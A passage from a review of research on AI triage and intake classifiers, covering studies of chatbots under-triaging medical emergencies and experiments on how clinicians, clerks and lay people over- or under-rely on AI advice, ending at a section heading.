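The 51.6% represents 33 misses in 64 responses about just two patients, one with a worsening asthma attack and the other with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Of the 33 misses, 28 were in the asthma case. In an additional test on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 responses. Pooling all six emergencies lowers the rate to 17%. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the software recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is likely to develop. Testing two illnesses is enough to show that this weakness exists, but not to estimate how often it would matter.

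Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a platform for physicians that retrieves medical literature before answering. It did much better than ChatGPT Health on emergencies, under-triaging 12.5% of them, but it over-triaged 68.0% of the cases that belonged at home. It also declined to answer 65 prompts. If refusals count as failures, the two products had almost the same overall accuracy, with OpenEvidence getting about 320 of the 480 clear cases right and ChatGPT Health 318. However, OpenEvidence missed 8 emergency presentations, while ChatGPT Health missed 33.

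Other tests do not show the same weakness at the extremes. In March 2026, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 psychiatric vignettes, using a similar four-level scale. The chatbots under-triaged only 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time by one level. They did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, getting 19.6% right. In 763 of their 786 errors, they rated the case as more urgent than it was.

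Much of this looks like a threshold problem, because the chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order but placed the boundaries between levels differently. Weilnhammer and colleagues derived a relabelling rule for each chatbot from one set of messages and applied it to differently worded messages about the same cases. Accuracy rose, and the relabelled results missed no more emergencies than before. An organisation could correct its own classifier in the same way, but it would have to check the rule on new cases.

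Some recent models are less cautious. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on 150 respiratory questions. Of the 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Rule-based software can miss emergencies too. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health advice service, missed one of five emergencies, an acute glaucoma that both ChatGPT and Gemini caught. But it recommended a call with a nurse, who might have caught the mistake.

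### Retests in other formats

OpenAI objected that the ChatGPT Health study did not reflect how people use the product. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions. The study's prompt ruled out follow-up questions and required a single-letter answer.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026) tested how much such rules matter. They ran the 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, sex and so on, through six later models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the vignettes as a patient might put them and let the models answer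 freely, the rate rose to 50%. When the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with one letter, the rate was 21%.

Two other language models scored the free answers, and all the "misses" were recommendations they classed as "within 24–48 hours". For the diabetic patient without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The scorers had to reduce that plan to one letter. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini models chose the emergency department in 10 of 75 runs when they had to give a letter, but recommended it in all 75 when they could answer freely.

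These results weaken the claim that language models in general miss half of emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so the results don't show that it has improved. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

The objection about format is weaker for an intake classifier than for a chatbot, because an intake classifier has to pick a queue. "Call us back if the headaches stop when you go outside" may be good advice for the householder, but the software still has to send the message to either the on-call engineer or sales. The heating company should therefore test its software with the output format it uses in practice.

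### Reassurance from friends and relatives

Some of the ChatGPT Health prompts included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". When an irrelevant opinion pulls a judgement towards itself, psychologists call the effect anchoring. In the edge cases, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark and in 8 of 240 without one.

Ramaswamy and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). That figure comes from a statistical model that allows for some vignettes being much more prone to shifts than others. The odds ratio from the raw counts is about 4.5, since the odds of a shift were 32/208 with a remark and 8/232 without. The share of responses that shifted rose fourfold, from 3.3% to 13.3%, so the odds ratio of 11.7 does not mean that a shift was 11.7 times as likely.

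The abstract of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* links the effect to friends or family who "minimized symptoms" and reports that most shifts were towards less urgent care. The majority was slim, at 21 of 40, and 8 of the 40 shifts happened without any remark. Some of the remarks were false alarms rather than reassurance. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, the under-triage rate in the paper's supplement was 13.4% with a remark and 17.9% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

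The study is therefore good evidence that an irrelevant opinion can change a close decision, but it provides no evidence that reassurance makes the software miss a clear emergency. For OpenEvidence, Jia and colleagues found practically no effect even in close cases (odds ratio 1.08).

### Warnings that do not change the recommendation

Some of ChatGPT Health's wrong answers included the finding that showed they were wrong. For the asthma patient, one explanation described the raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but ChatGPT Health still recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. Several explanations cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassurance. For the diabetic patient, explanations correctly identified early or mild ketoacidosis, which is an emergency by definition, but then pointed to stable vital signs.

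Other models have made similar mistakes. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* describes a test case of a 58-year-old with diabetes, a mild fever, and numbness and swelling around the groin, which suggested an early, fast-spreading tissue infection. Claude partly attributed the numbness to diabetic nerve damage and recommended a routine appointment "today or tomorrow". In the psychiatric test, Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots often recognised a severe deterioration but rated it below an emergency because the patient had no active suicidal intent or was not violent.

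In each case, the software discounted one alarming sign because another was absent. A reviewer who can read the software's explanation at least sees the warning, although the reassuring words next to it may be just as persuasive.

ChatGPT Health also has an alert, a banner that links to the American suicide and crisis helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with a vignette about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt described only symptoms and history. When the researchers added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide, it appeared in none. Across seven scenarios of suicidal thoughts, each with and without test results, the banner appeared in 4 of the 14 vignettes.

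Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institution, quotes senior author Girish Nadkarni calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The evidence that they were inverted is weaker than the evidence that they were unreliable. According to the supplement, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients with a suicide method in mind and in 23 of 96 responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method. All 23 came from one scenario, in which the patient's antidepressants had failed.

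### Fixing on the main complaint

The householder's boiler message opens with a routine matter and mentions the urgent one in passing. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem in emergency departments, where a nurse first asks what is wrong and then gathers details. The researchers showed six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, progressively more of each conversation, asking for a triage level from 1 to 5 at five points. Language models wrote 425 of the conversations from hospital records, and two clinicians wrote another 50.

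The study measures agreement with the correct levels by quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 with complete hospital records and lower on the conversations. Their scores on the conversations hardly improved after the first four turns, which contained the main complaint, and deleting later turns made almost no difference. When the researchers moved the complaint to the end, the scores returned to their usual level once it appeared, so the models seem to depend more on the complaint itself than on its position.

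Three experienced clinicians read 50 of the same conversations and could decide when they had read enough. They tended to wait longer than the models and scored at least 0.887, compared with 0.295 for the best model.

When the researchers asked Claude and GPT-5.5 to list warning signs from the later turns, the two agreed on an average of 3.8 in the most urgent simulated cases and 1.8 in the least urgent, so the models had not simply overlooked the later information. Yet in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on, to about half its initial value in one model and about a sixth in another. Letting the models reason at length before answering did not solve the problem.

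Each conversation concerned one patient's condition, so the experiment does not show how a model would handle two unrelated requests in one message. But it does give the heating company a reason to have its software check for signs of danger separately, instead of relying on one label for the whole message.

### Changes of wording

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patients' descriptions in more colourful or more uncertain language, or changed or removed the patient's gender. Physicians and five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, then judged whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. On the original texts, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points on the colourful versions.

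Because a rewrite might have changed the medical content by accident, the researchers repeated the analysis with only those cases in which most physicians gave the same answer before and after. On these cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, averaged over all the kinds of rewriting, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. MedGemma-27B's fell by only 1.3, although it had the lowest accuracy on the original texts, so a model's score on tidy cases is a poor guide to how stable it will be.

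GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and none of them tested the effect of spelling or dialect. A company whose customers write in a second language or call with strong regional accents would need to test these effects itself. Evidence on demographic details is also incomplete. ChatGPT Health's recommendations did not differ significantly by race or sex, but the results are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

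Wording can also affect the reviewer. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), summaries written by a language model changed the decisions of human readers but not those of the models. A clerk who reads a summary of the boiler message may therefore decide differently from one who reads the message itself.

### Confidence that does not distinguish right from wrong

Weilnhammer and colleagues asked each chatbot to rate its confidence. Of the 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. A rule that sent low-confidence cases to a person would have caught none of those emergencies.

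Asking the same chatbot again would not have helped much, because its answers hardly varied between repeated calls. Adding a second model may not help either. In the experiment by Srirag and colleagues, the six models agreed with one another more than with the correct answers, so an organisation that reviewed only the cases where two of them disagreed would miss the errors they share.

### Requests that do not fit, and screening for legal aid

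A prompt that requires one of four letters offers no option for a request that fits none of them or lacks essential facts. OpenEvidence refused to choose in 6.8% of its responses, always when the patient described only symptoms and did not need care quickly. Such a refusal is useful if someone takes over the case, but otherwise the case goes no further.

American legal-aid organisations have to turn away many requests that fall outside their rules, and applicants may wait on the phone for hours to find out whether they qualify. Steenhuis and Westermann (2024), in *Getting in the Door*, describe a tool for tenants in Missouri that gives a language model an organisation's rules and the tenant's description of the problem. The model can answer that the tenant qualifies or does not qualify, or it can ask a question. The prompt's top priority was to avoid rejecting anyone who qualifies.

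Steenhuis and Westermann tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 16 scenarios under the rules of three organisations. In 384 answers, the models wrongly rejected a tenant 3 times, wrongly accepted one 49 times and asked an unnecessary question 83 times. Wrongful rejections were rare largely because the models rarely rejected anyone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected only 28% of the tenants it should have rejected. GPT-4-turbo, the best model overall, rejected 76% and had an F1 score of 0.82, which combines the share of a model's answers of each kind that are right with the share of cases of that kind that it finds. GPT-4-turbo may have led because Steenhuis and Westermann had used it to refine the prompt.

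Two of GPT-4-turbo's nine apparent errors were mistakes in the answer key. In one, a landlord had threatened to evict a tenant over a support animal. The researchers had marked the case as a rejection, but the threat was enough for the tenant to qualify under the rules for Kansas City.

They also wrote 11 conversations in which a tenant revealed the facts gradually. An experienced legal-aid lawyer judged the outcome correct in 73% of them and found that the software had missed useful questions in 63%. The lawyer still gave the software full marks for clarity and overall satisfaction, so a clear, satisfying conversation doesn't show that the software asked the necessary questions.

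### When the experts disagree about the answer

Of the 33 emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed, 28 involved one asthma patient, and physicians may disagree about whether that case was an emergency. A physician who checked the retest by Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the patient had to go to the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay in such a case, and their three physicians worked from clinical guidelines. One dissenting physician doesn't overturn their judgment, but whether those 28 responses count as misses depends on who is right.

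Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty with real data in *From Days to Minutes*. They work for AnsibleHealth, a company that monitors chronically ill patients at home, and they tested its agent Sentinel, which used Claude Opus 4.6 to look up a patient's records and rate a new blood pressure, oxygen or weight reading. The test used 500 past readings, and three clinicians from a group of six also rated each one. Two clinicians rating the same reading agreed only 59.7% of the time. One physician rated 20 readings twice and gave the same answer for 11 of them.

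Measured against the majority of clinicians, Sentinel caught 23 of 24 emergencies, over-triaged 22.5% of readings and under-triaged 8.1%. Two other physicians re-graded the 17 cases that Sentinel had graded at least two levels above the majority. One sided with the original clinicians in 2 cases and the other in 1. After discussion, they agreed that none of the 17 was true over-triage.

Some of the apparent false alarms were probably justified. One patient, an 87-year-old just out of hospital, had gained more than five kilograms in about two days, a possible sign of fluid retention, yet most clinicians had rated the case "not an issue". The re-grading is still weak evidence that Sentinel rarely over-triages. The physicians could see Sentinel's reasoning before they decided, which may have swayed them. "Not over-triage" also included cases they rated less urgent than Sentinel had but more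 urgent than the original majority had. The physicians examined 17 of the 105 apparent over-triage cases and none of the 38 apparent under-triage cases, so the exercise could only improve Sentinel's record. A fairer check would hide the software's reasoning and sample both kinds of cases.

### What vignettes leave out

Vignettes usually contain all the facts needed to classify them, but real enquiries often don't. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) examined 3,847 questions that people in the Czech Republic had put to a legal service based on GPT-4, and about 70% contained no facts about the person's situation. GPT-4o sorted the questions and nobody checked the results, so the percentage is only a rough guide. *PLawBench* (2026), a set of legal test cases, allows for clients describing their problems vaguely and sometimes concealing facts that would count against them.

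Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that software which fails with clean information is unlikely to do better with incomplete messages. But a real patient can answer questions. In their retest, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 37% of the free answers asked the patient something and 60% made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on facts the model didn't have. No one replied, so the test scored the model's first response as if it were the final advice. They suggest writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a model gets the relevant facts if it asks for them. For the heating company, this would mean preparing an answer to "Does anyone feel unwell?" and counting how often the software asks.

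The mix of cases is artificial too. A quarter of the psychiatric vignettes were emergencies, and a little under two-thirds of the cases the chatbots rated as emergencies really were. If only 1% of incoming messages were emergencies and the chatbots made errors at the same rates, that share would fall to about 5%. Vignettes can therefore help estimate sensitivity, but the company needs a sample of its own enquiries to find out how many false alarms its clerks would face.

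Finally, a vignette test ends when the software answers, so it doesn't measure what people do with the answer. Members of the public who consult a chatbot may misunderstand or ignore its advice, and a clerk may correct a wrong label or confirm it without reading the message.

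## Experiments on why people accept wrong classifications

A clerk who confirms a wrong label may have abandoned a correct opinion or already held the same wrong one. The company's log looks the same in both cases. To tell these cases apart, experimenters need to know what the clerk would have decided without the software.

### Decisions before and after advice

The usual method comes from research on human advisers. A participant makes a decision, receives advice and then decides again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use this sequence to define two measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) concerns cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right:

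RAIR = switches to the right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice.

Relative self-reliance (RSR) concerns the opposite cases:

RSR = refusals to switch to the wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice.

Both equal 1 for someone who always chooses the better of the two answers. Suppose a clerk at the heating company labels 100 messages as urgent or routine, then sees the classifier's label for each and may change the answer.

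| Clerk's first answer | Classifier's label | Messages | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |

The clerk's RAIR is 12/20, or 0.60, and the RSR is 7/10, or 0.70. With the classifier's help, the clerk improves from 74 right answers to 83. The classifier alone gets 84, so a clerk who accepted every label would have done slightly better, with an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. A clerk who always knew when to switch would have got 94 right.

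An older measure counts every wrong label the clerk ends up agreeing with as overreliance, which here means 9 of 16. In 6 of those 9 cases, the clerk had already made the same mistake unaided. Schemmer and colleagues count only the other 3, in which the clerk gave up a right answer. Those 3 are also the clearest cases of overreliance in the sense that the person could have known better, because the clerk's first answer was right. Researchers have not settled on one measure. Of the 22 experiments that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews, ten use the older measure and ten use the newer one.

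The newer measures exclude all cases in which the person and the software agree from the start, which could hide some harm. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI system's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A clerk inclined to treat the boiler message as a sales enquiry might reread it if the software disagreed, but has little reason to if the software also labels it "routine".

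The procedure also makes people form an opinion before they see the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) treats this as an advantage, because participants can't base their answer on the recommendation alone. But many clerks see the label before they read the message, so these experiments may underestimate how often clerks overrely on it. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review asked for a first answer, and 20 used novices. Trials with working staff, such as the one with emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen, are a better guide to what professionals do.

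Even an attentive clerk can't always reach high scores on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues explain that people can tell good advice from bad only if the errors have some pattern. If a classifier's errors were completely random, the clerk's best policy would be to always follow it if it was more accurate than the clerk, and never follow it otherwise.

### Physicians who received erroneous diagnoses

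In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

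Three other physicians graded the reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors didn't lower scores in the three cases without them, the loss in the other three was about twice as large.

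Scores for the leading diagnosis alone were 90.5% and 76.1%. The scale in the trial's registration, reproduced by MedPath, gives half marks for a reasonable alternative, so these scores aren't the shares of cases that the physicians diagnosed correctly. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the difference isn't due to one group using it more. Despite their training, the physicians were evidently still susceptible to wrong advice. A 2026 trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, has since tested a further safeguard.

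Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, not automation bias. A physician who receives a wrong laboratory result will also make worse diagnoses, and nobody would call that a bias towards laboratories. The objection has force because both groups received AI advice. The gap between their scores, which is registered as a measure of automation bias, compares good advice with bad advice.

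A control group without any AI would show how much harm the bad advice did. If unaided physicians scored 85%, the planted errors greatly lowered the scores of the physicians who saw them. If unaided physicians scored 73%, the errors did no net harm, and the whole gap came from good advice helping the other group. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) included such a group, comparing physicians who had a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources.

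The cockpit experiments of the 1990s also compared people with and without automation. In a simulated flight task, Skitka and colleagues found that when an automated aid failed to report an event, participants who had the aid missed the event more often than participants who had only the instruments. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest for intake work, because watching gauges is quite different from reading a customer's message. But their comparison showed the effect of the aid itself, which the physicians' trial could not do.

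Adding a group without AI still wouldn't fully answer Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, because any bad advice might lower scores below the unaided level. A group that received the same wrong diagnoses from a human colleague would settle the question. If its scores fell just as far, the wrong information would be the cause, but if they fell less, physicians would be trusting the AI more than a colleague. A heating company's remedy depends on which is true. Warning clerks about software makes sense if they trust it more than they would trust a colleague, but if any plausible wrong suggestion misleads them, it may be better to withhold the suggestion until they have read the message.

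### Replies that doctors sent with the errors left in

In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with a complete reply drafted by an AI system. Four drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them as a misspelt medicine, outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

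The last two are under-triage, although the drafts carried no urgency label. A reply that tells a parent how to care for a child with a stomach bug implicitly classifies the case as routine, and the doctor has to notice this classification before questioning it. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged the omission in the child's case.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that participants missed, on average, two-thirds of the erroneous drafts. At least 13 doctors (65%) missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each erroneous draft unedited, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft and left the error in place. An organisation that counts edits as proof of careful review would have counted some of these failures as successes.

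Afterwards, 90% of the participants said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use. Qualified reviewers let most of the errors through, but the simulation had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it can't show how many would have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis anyway.

Doctors may be more sceptical in their own practices. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that in pilots with real patients, clinicians seldom used AI drafts and nearly always had to edit them. Low use gave them fewer opportunities to pass on an error, but they also ignored some drafts that might have saved them time. The pilots don't show how often clinicians caught dangerous errors in the drafts they used.

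### Hiring recommendations

The most important property of a screening tool may be a pattern that appears only across many decisions. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) examined this with 528 participants who chose job candidates for interview. Each participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Four of the candidates were qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The researchers had checked that the four work histories were about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. The "AI" was a simulation that the researchers could set to favour either group.

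Without recommendations, participants showed no significant racial preference. For well-paid jobs, they picked two white candidates and one non-white candidate about 49% of the time. That share rose to 90% when the software recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the software had a milder bias, modelled on the behaviour of real language models, it favoured white candidates for well-paid jobs about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time.

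Having a low opinion of the software gave participants limited protection from its influence. Those who rated its recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when it recommended only non-white candidates. If clerks say in a survey that they distrust the classifier, that is therefore weak evidence that they ignore it.

The candidates were about equally qualified, so participants who followed the recommendation gave up nothing visible, and using it to break a tie was reasonable given what they knew. The 90% is therefore not the rate at which people accept bad advice. The software never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment can't show how many participants would have accepted that. It does show that a person reviewing one short list at a time will probably not correct a bias across many lists, so someone has to look at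 the totals.

### A classifier that keeps giving the same answer

People in the hiring experiment followed a biased system closely, but bias can also lead people to disregard a system's advice. For *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), von Felten, Schöning and colleagues asked 46 lay participants in Britain to decide from lists of symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, a tropical disease. Each participant judged 60 patients with advice from a program trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and 60 with advice from a program trained mostly on dengue cases. The order was random, and participants didn't know how the programs differed. The researchers selected the patients so that each program was right exactly half the time.

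| | Balanced program | Skewed program |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR (accepting right advice after a wrong first answer) | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| RSR (keeping a right first answer against wrong advice) | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Participants resisted the skewed program's mistakes somewhat better, but they rejected nearly all the correct advice that could have helped them. Someone who measured only overreliance would have judged the skewed program safer. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the one-sided pattern and began ignoring the program's advice.

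Some of this underreliance may have been sensible. The instructions described dengue as very rare and mentioned only six locally acquired cases in Europe, so participants had good reason to doubt a program that kept diagnosing it. Rejecting the advice still counted as underreliance when the answer key listed dengue.

The experiment also examined base rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Before seeing any advice, participants correctly chose dengue less often than a cold, but they chose influenza about as often as a cold. Advice from the skewed program then doubled the odds of answering "dengue" rather than a cold, compared with advice from the balanced program. As the trials went on, participants using the skewed program also chose dengue more often in their first answers, before they saw its advice.

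People can apparently reject a program's individual suggestions and still absorb its general tendency. If that holds for intake work, clerks who see "routine" beside nearly every message might become slower to recognise an emergency, even in messages they read before the label appears. The evidence for this is thin, because the study had only 46 participants and the researchers added the analysis of changes over time after registering their plan. The drop in RAIR is better supported, since every participant used both programs and the difference was very large. But both programs were wrong half the time, so these reliance rates probably don't carry over to a classifier that is usually right.

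### False alarms, misses and trust

False alarms make a clerk less willing to act on the next flag, so after a week of them the clerk might dismiss a real emergency. A miss, if the clerk hears about it, makes the clerk less willing to leave cleared cases unread. Even one well-publicised miss might lead the clerk to start rereading every routine message and fall behind with the urgent ones.

Clerks see false alarms more often than missed emergencies. At the heating company, the clerk works through hundreds of false alarms a week, but the missed emergencies are among cleared messages that nobody reads. The clerk may therefore lose confidence in flags while still trusting clearances. The company could correct this by telling clerks about the misses that its audits find.

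Base rate neglect makes the false alarms look worse than they are. A clerk who hears that the classifier has a sensitivity of 85% may expect 85% of its flags to be genuine. Von Felten and colleagues note this confusion even among physicians. When only about 15% of the flags turn out to be genuine, the clerk will reasonably conclude that the software is broken, though it may be working as designed.

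The dengue experiment is consistent with the idea that too many flags of one kind make people ignore the correct ones. It can't separate the effects of false alarms and missed cases, because each wrong dengue classification was both a false alarm for dengue and a missed case of influenza or a cold. A better experiment would keep the total number of errors constant, vary the proportion of false alarms, and measure separately how people treat flagged and cleared cases.

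### Members of the public and chatbots

When people ask a chatbot whether they need a doctor, they judge its answer themselves, without a clerk to review it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant received up to two of ten medical scenarios, chose one of five levels of care from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind the choice. Three groups had to consult a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

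When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as these participants, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

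Some of the loss occurred before the chatbot gave any advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant supplied more later. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, depending on the model, well below their results with the full text.

The larger loss came afterwards, when participants failed to take up correct suggestions, partly because these were hard to pick out. The chatbots typically suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of their suggestions were relevant. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, so they did hardly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

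Many participants had the right answer on the screen and didn't use it, which is closer to underreliance, so the study is not mainly evidence of overreliance. Nobody recorded what participants would have answered before the conversation, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated. Some participants also had no way to know that a slightly different message would have produced the opposite advice. Two of them described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

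*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a hospital physician's commentary, concludes that patients should not use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. Bean and colleagues' results support this view for diagnosis. For the level of care, they show that chatbots were no better than search engines, but not that they were worse. Participants in all groups tended to underestimate the urgency. The conversations took place from August to October 2024, and current models would probably do better when given the full scenario, but Bean and colleagues doubt that this would necessarily help people who leave out symptoms or can't tell which suggestion to believe.

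They also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, much more often than the real participants. Their results predicted only weakly which scenarios real people would find difficult. A company that tests its intake chatbot on simulated customers could therefore overestimate how well it will work for real customers.

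### Which mechanisms researchers have tested

The experiments show that wrong outputs influence people, but they are less clear about why. Several mechanisms could lead the clerk to accept the label "routine" for the boiler message, and an experiment can isolate one only by varying it while holding the others constant.

The label could act as an anchor, as a friend's remark did in some of the ChatGPT Health tests. An experiment could test this directly by showing the label to some people before they judge the case and to others afterwards. Most reliance experiments don't make this comparison, because all their participants answer first. Von Felten and colleagues cite research on a related effect, in which a good first impression of an AI system made people more likely to overrely on it later. People may therefore trust a classifier too much after it labels its first fifty messages correctly.

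There is better evidence that people accept wrong labels to save effort, weighing the work of checking a label against the benefit of catching a mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes experiments in which people overrelied less when a right answer was worth more to them, and more when the task was difficult. Wilson and colleagues cite a similar finding by Cao and Huang, whose participants were less likely to overrely when tasks were easy. If effort is the cause, highlighting "headaches since Wednesday" beside the label should help more than a reminder to be vigilant, because it makes the label easier to check.

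Fluent wording is a popular explanation for why people accept language models' errors, and NEJM Clinician uses the phrase "fluency trap" in its summary of the trial with Pakistani physicians. But that trial did not vary the wording, so it did not test this explanation. To do that, researchers would have to give one group a wrong diagnosis in polished prose and another group the same diagnosis in a bare list. In the study by Bean and colleagues, one participant justified a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". This suggests that tone can matter, but one remark is not enough to tell how often it does.

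Time pressure is an equally plausible explanation, but these experiments didn't vary it. Every hiring participant had four minutes, and every physician had 75 minutes for six cases, an average of 12.5 minutes per case. Participants in both experiments followed wrong or biased advice, so people don't have to be extremely rushed to do this. The experiments don't show whether the physicians would have done better with an hour per case, or much worse with two minutes.

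Diffused responsibility would lead clerks to check less because they think the software, its supplier or the next person in the process is responsible for the result. None of the experiments on physicians, drafts or hiring varied who was responsible for mistakes. The patients and candidates were fictitious, so wrong answers could not harm anyone real. That could have made participants careless, or it could have removed the temptation clerks have at work to accept a classification because "the system said so" may protect them from blame.

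Seeing mostly correct outputs may matter most for intake. Biro and colleagues suggest that their doctors became less vigilant because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound, but they did not test this by varying the share of bad drafts. The dengue experiment held accuracy constant and changed only the pattern of errors. In all three experiments with planted or selected errors, mistakes were far more common than among the heating company's cleared messages, where a clerk doing an audit would find one emergency in 628. The dengue programs gave wrong advice half the time, physicians in the error group received wrong recommendations in half their cases, and 22% of the drafted replies contained an error. If vigilance falls as software becomes more reliable, the experiments have tested people under conditions that make errors unusually easy to catch.

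## Experiments on ways to make reviewers check more carefully

A remedy for overreliance can also make reviewers distrust correct labels. Suppose the clerk who labelled 100 messages before seeing the classifier's labels now gets an on-screen warning. If the warning raises the clerk's resistance to wrong labels (RSR) from 0.70 to 0.90, the clerk keeps two more right answers out of ten. If it also lowers the clerk's acceptance of helpful labels (RAIR) from 0.60 to 0.50, the clerk loses two right answers out of twenty, and the total correct stays at 83. The warning would still look successful in an experiment that examined only wrong labels.

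Most tests of remedies come from medical diagnosis or from laboratory tasks with online volunteers. Few involve anything like intake work.

### Flags instead of recommendations

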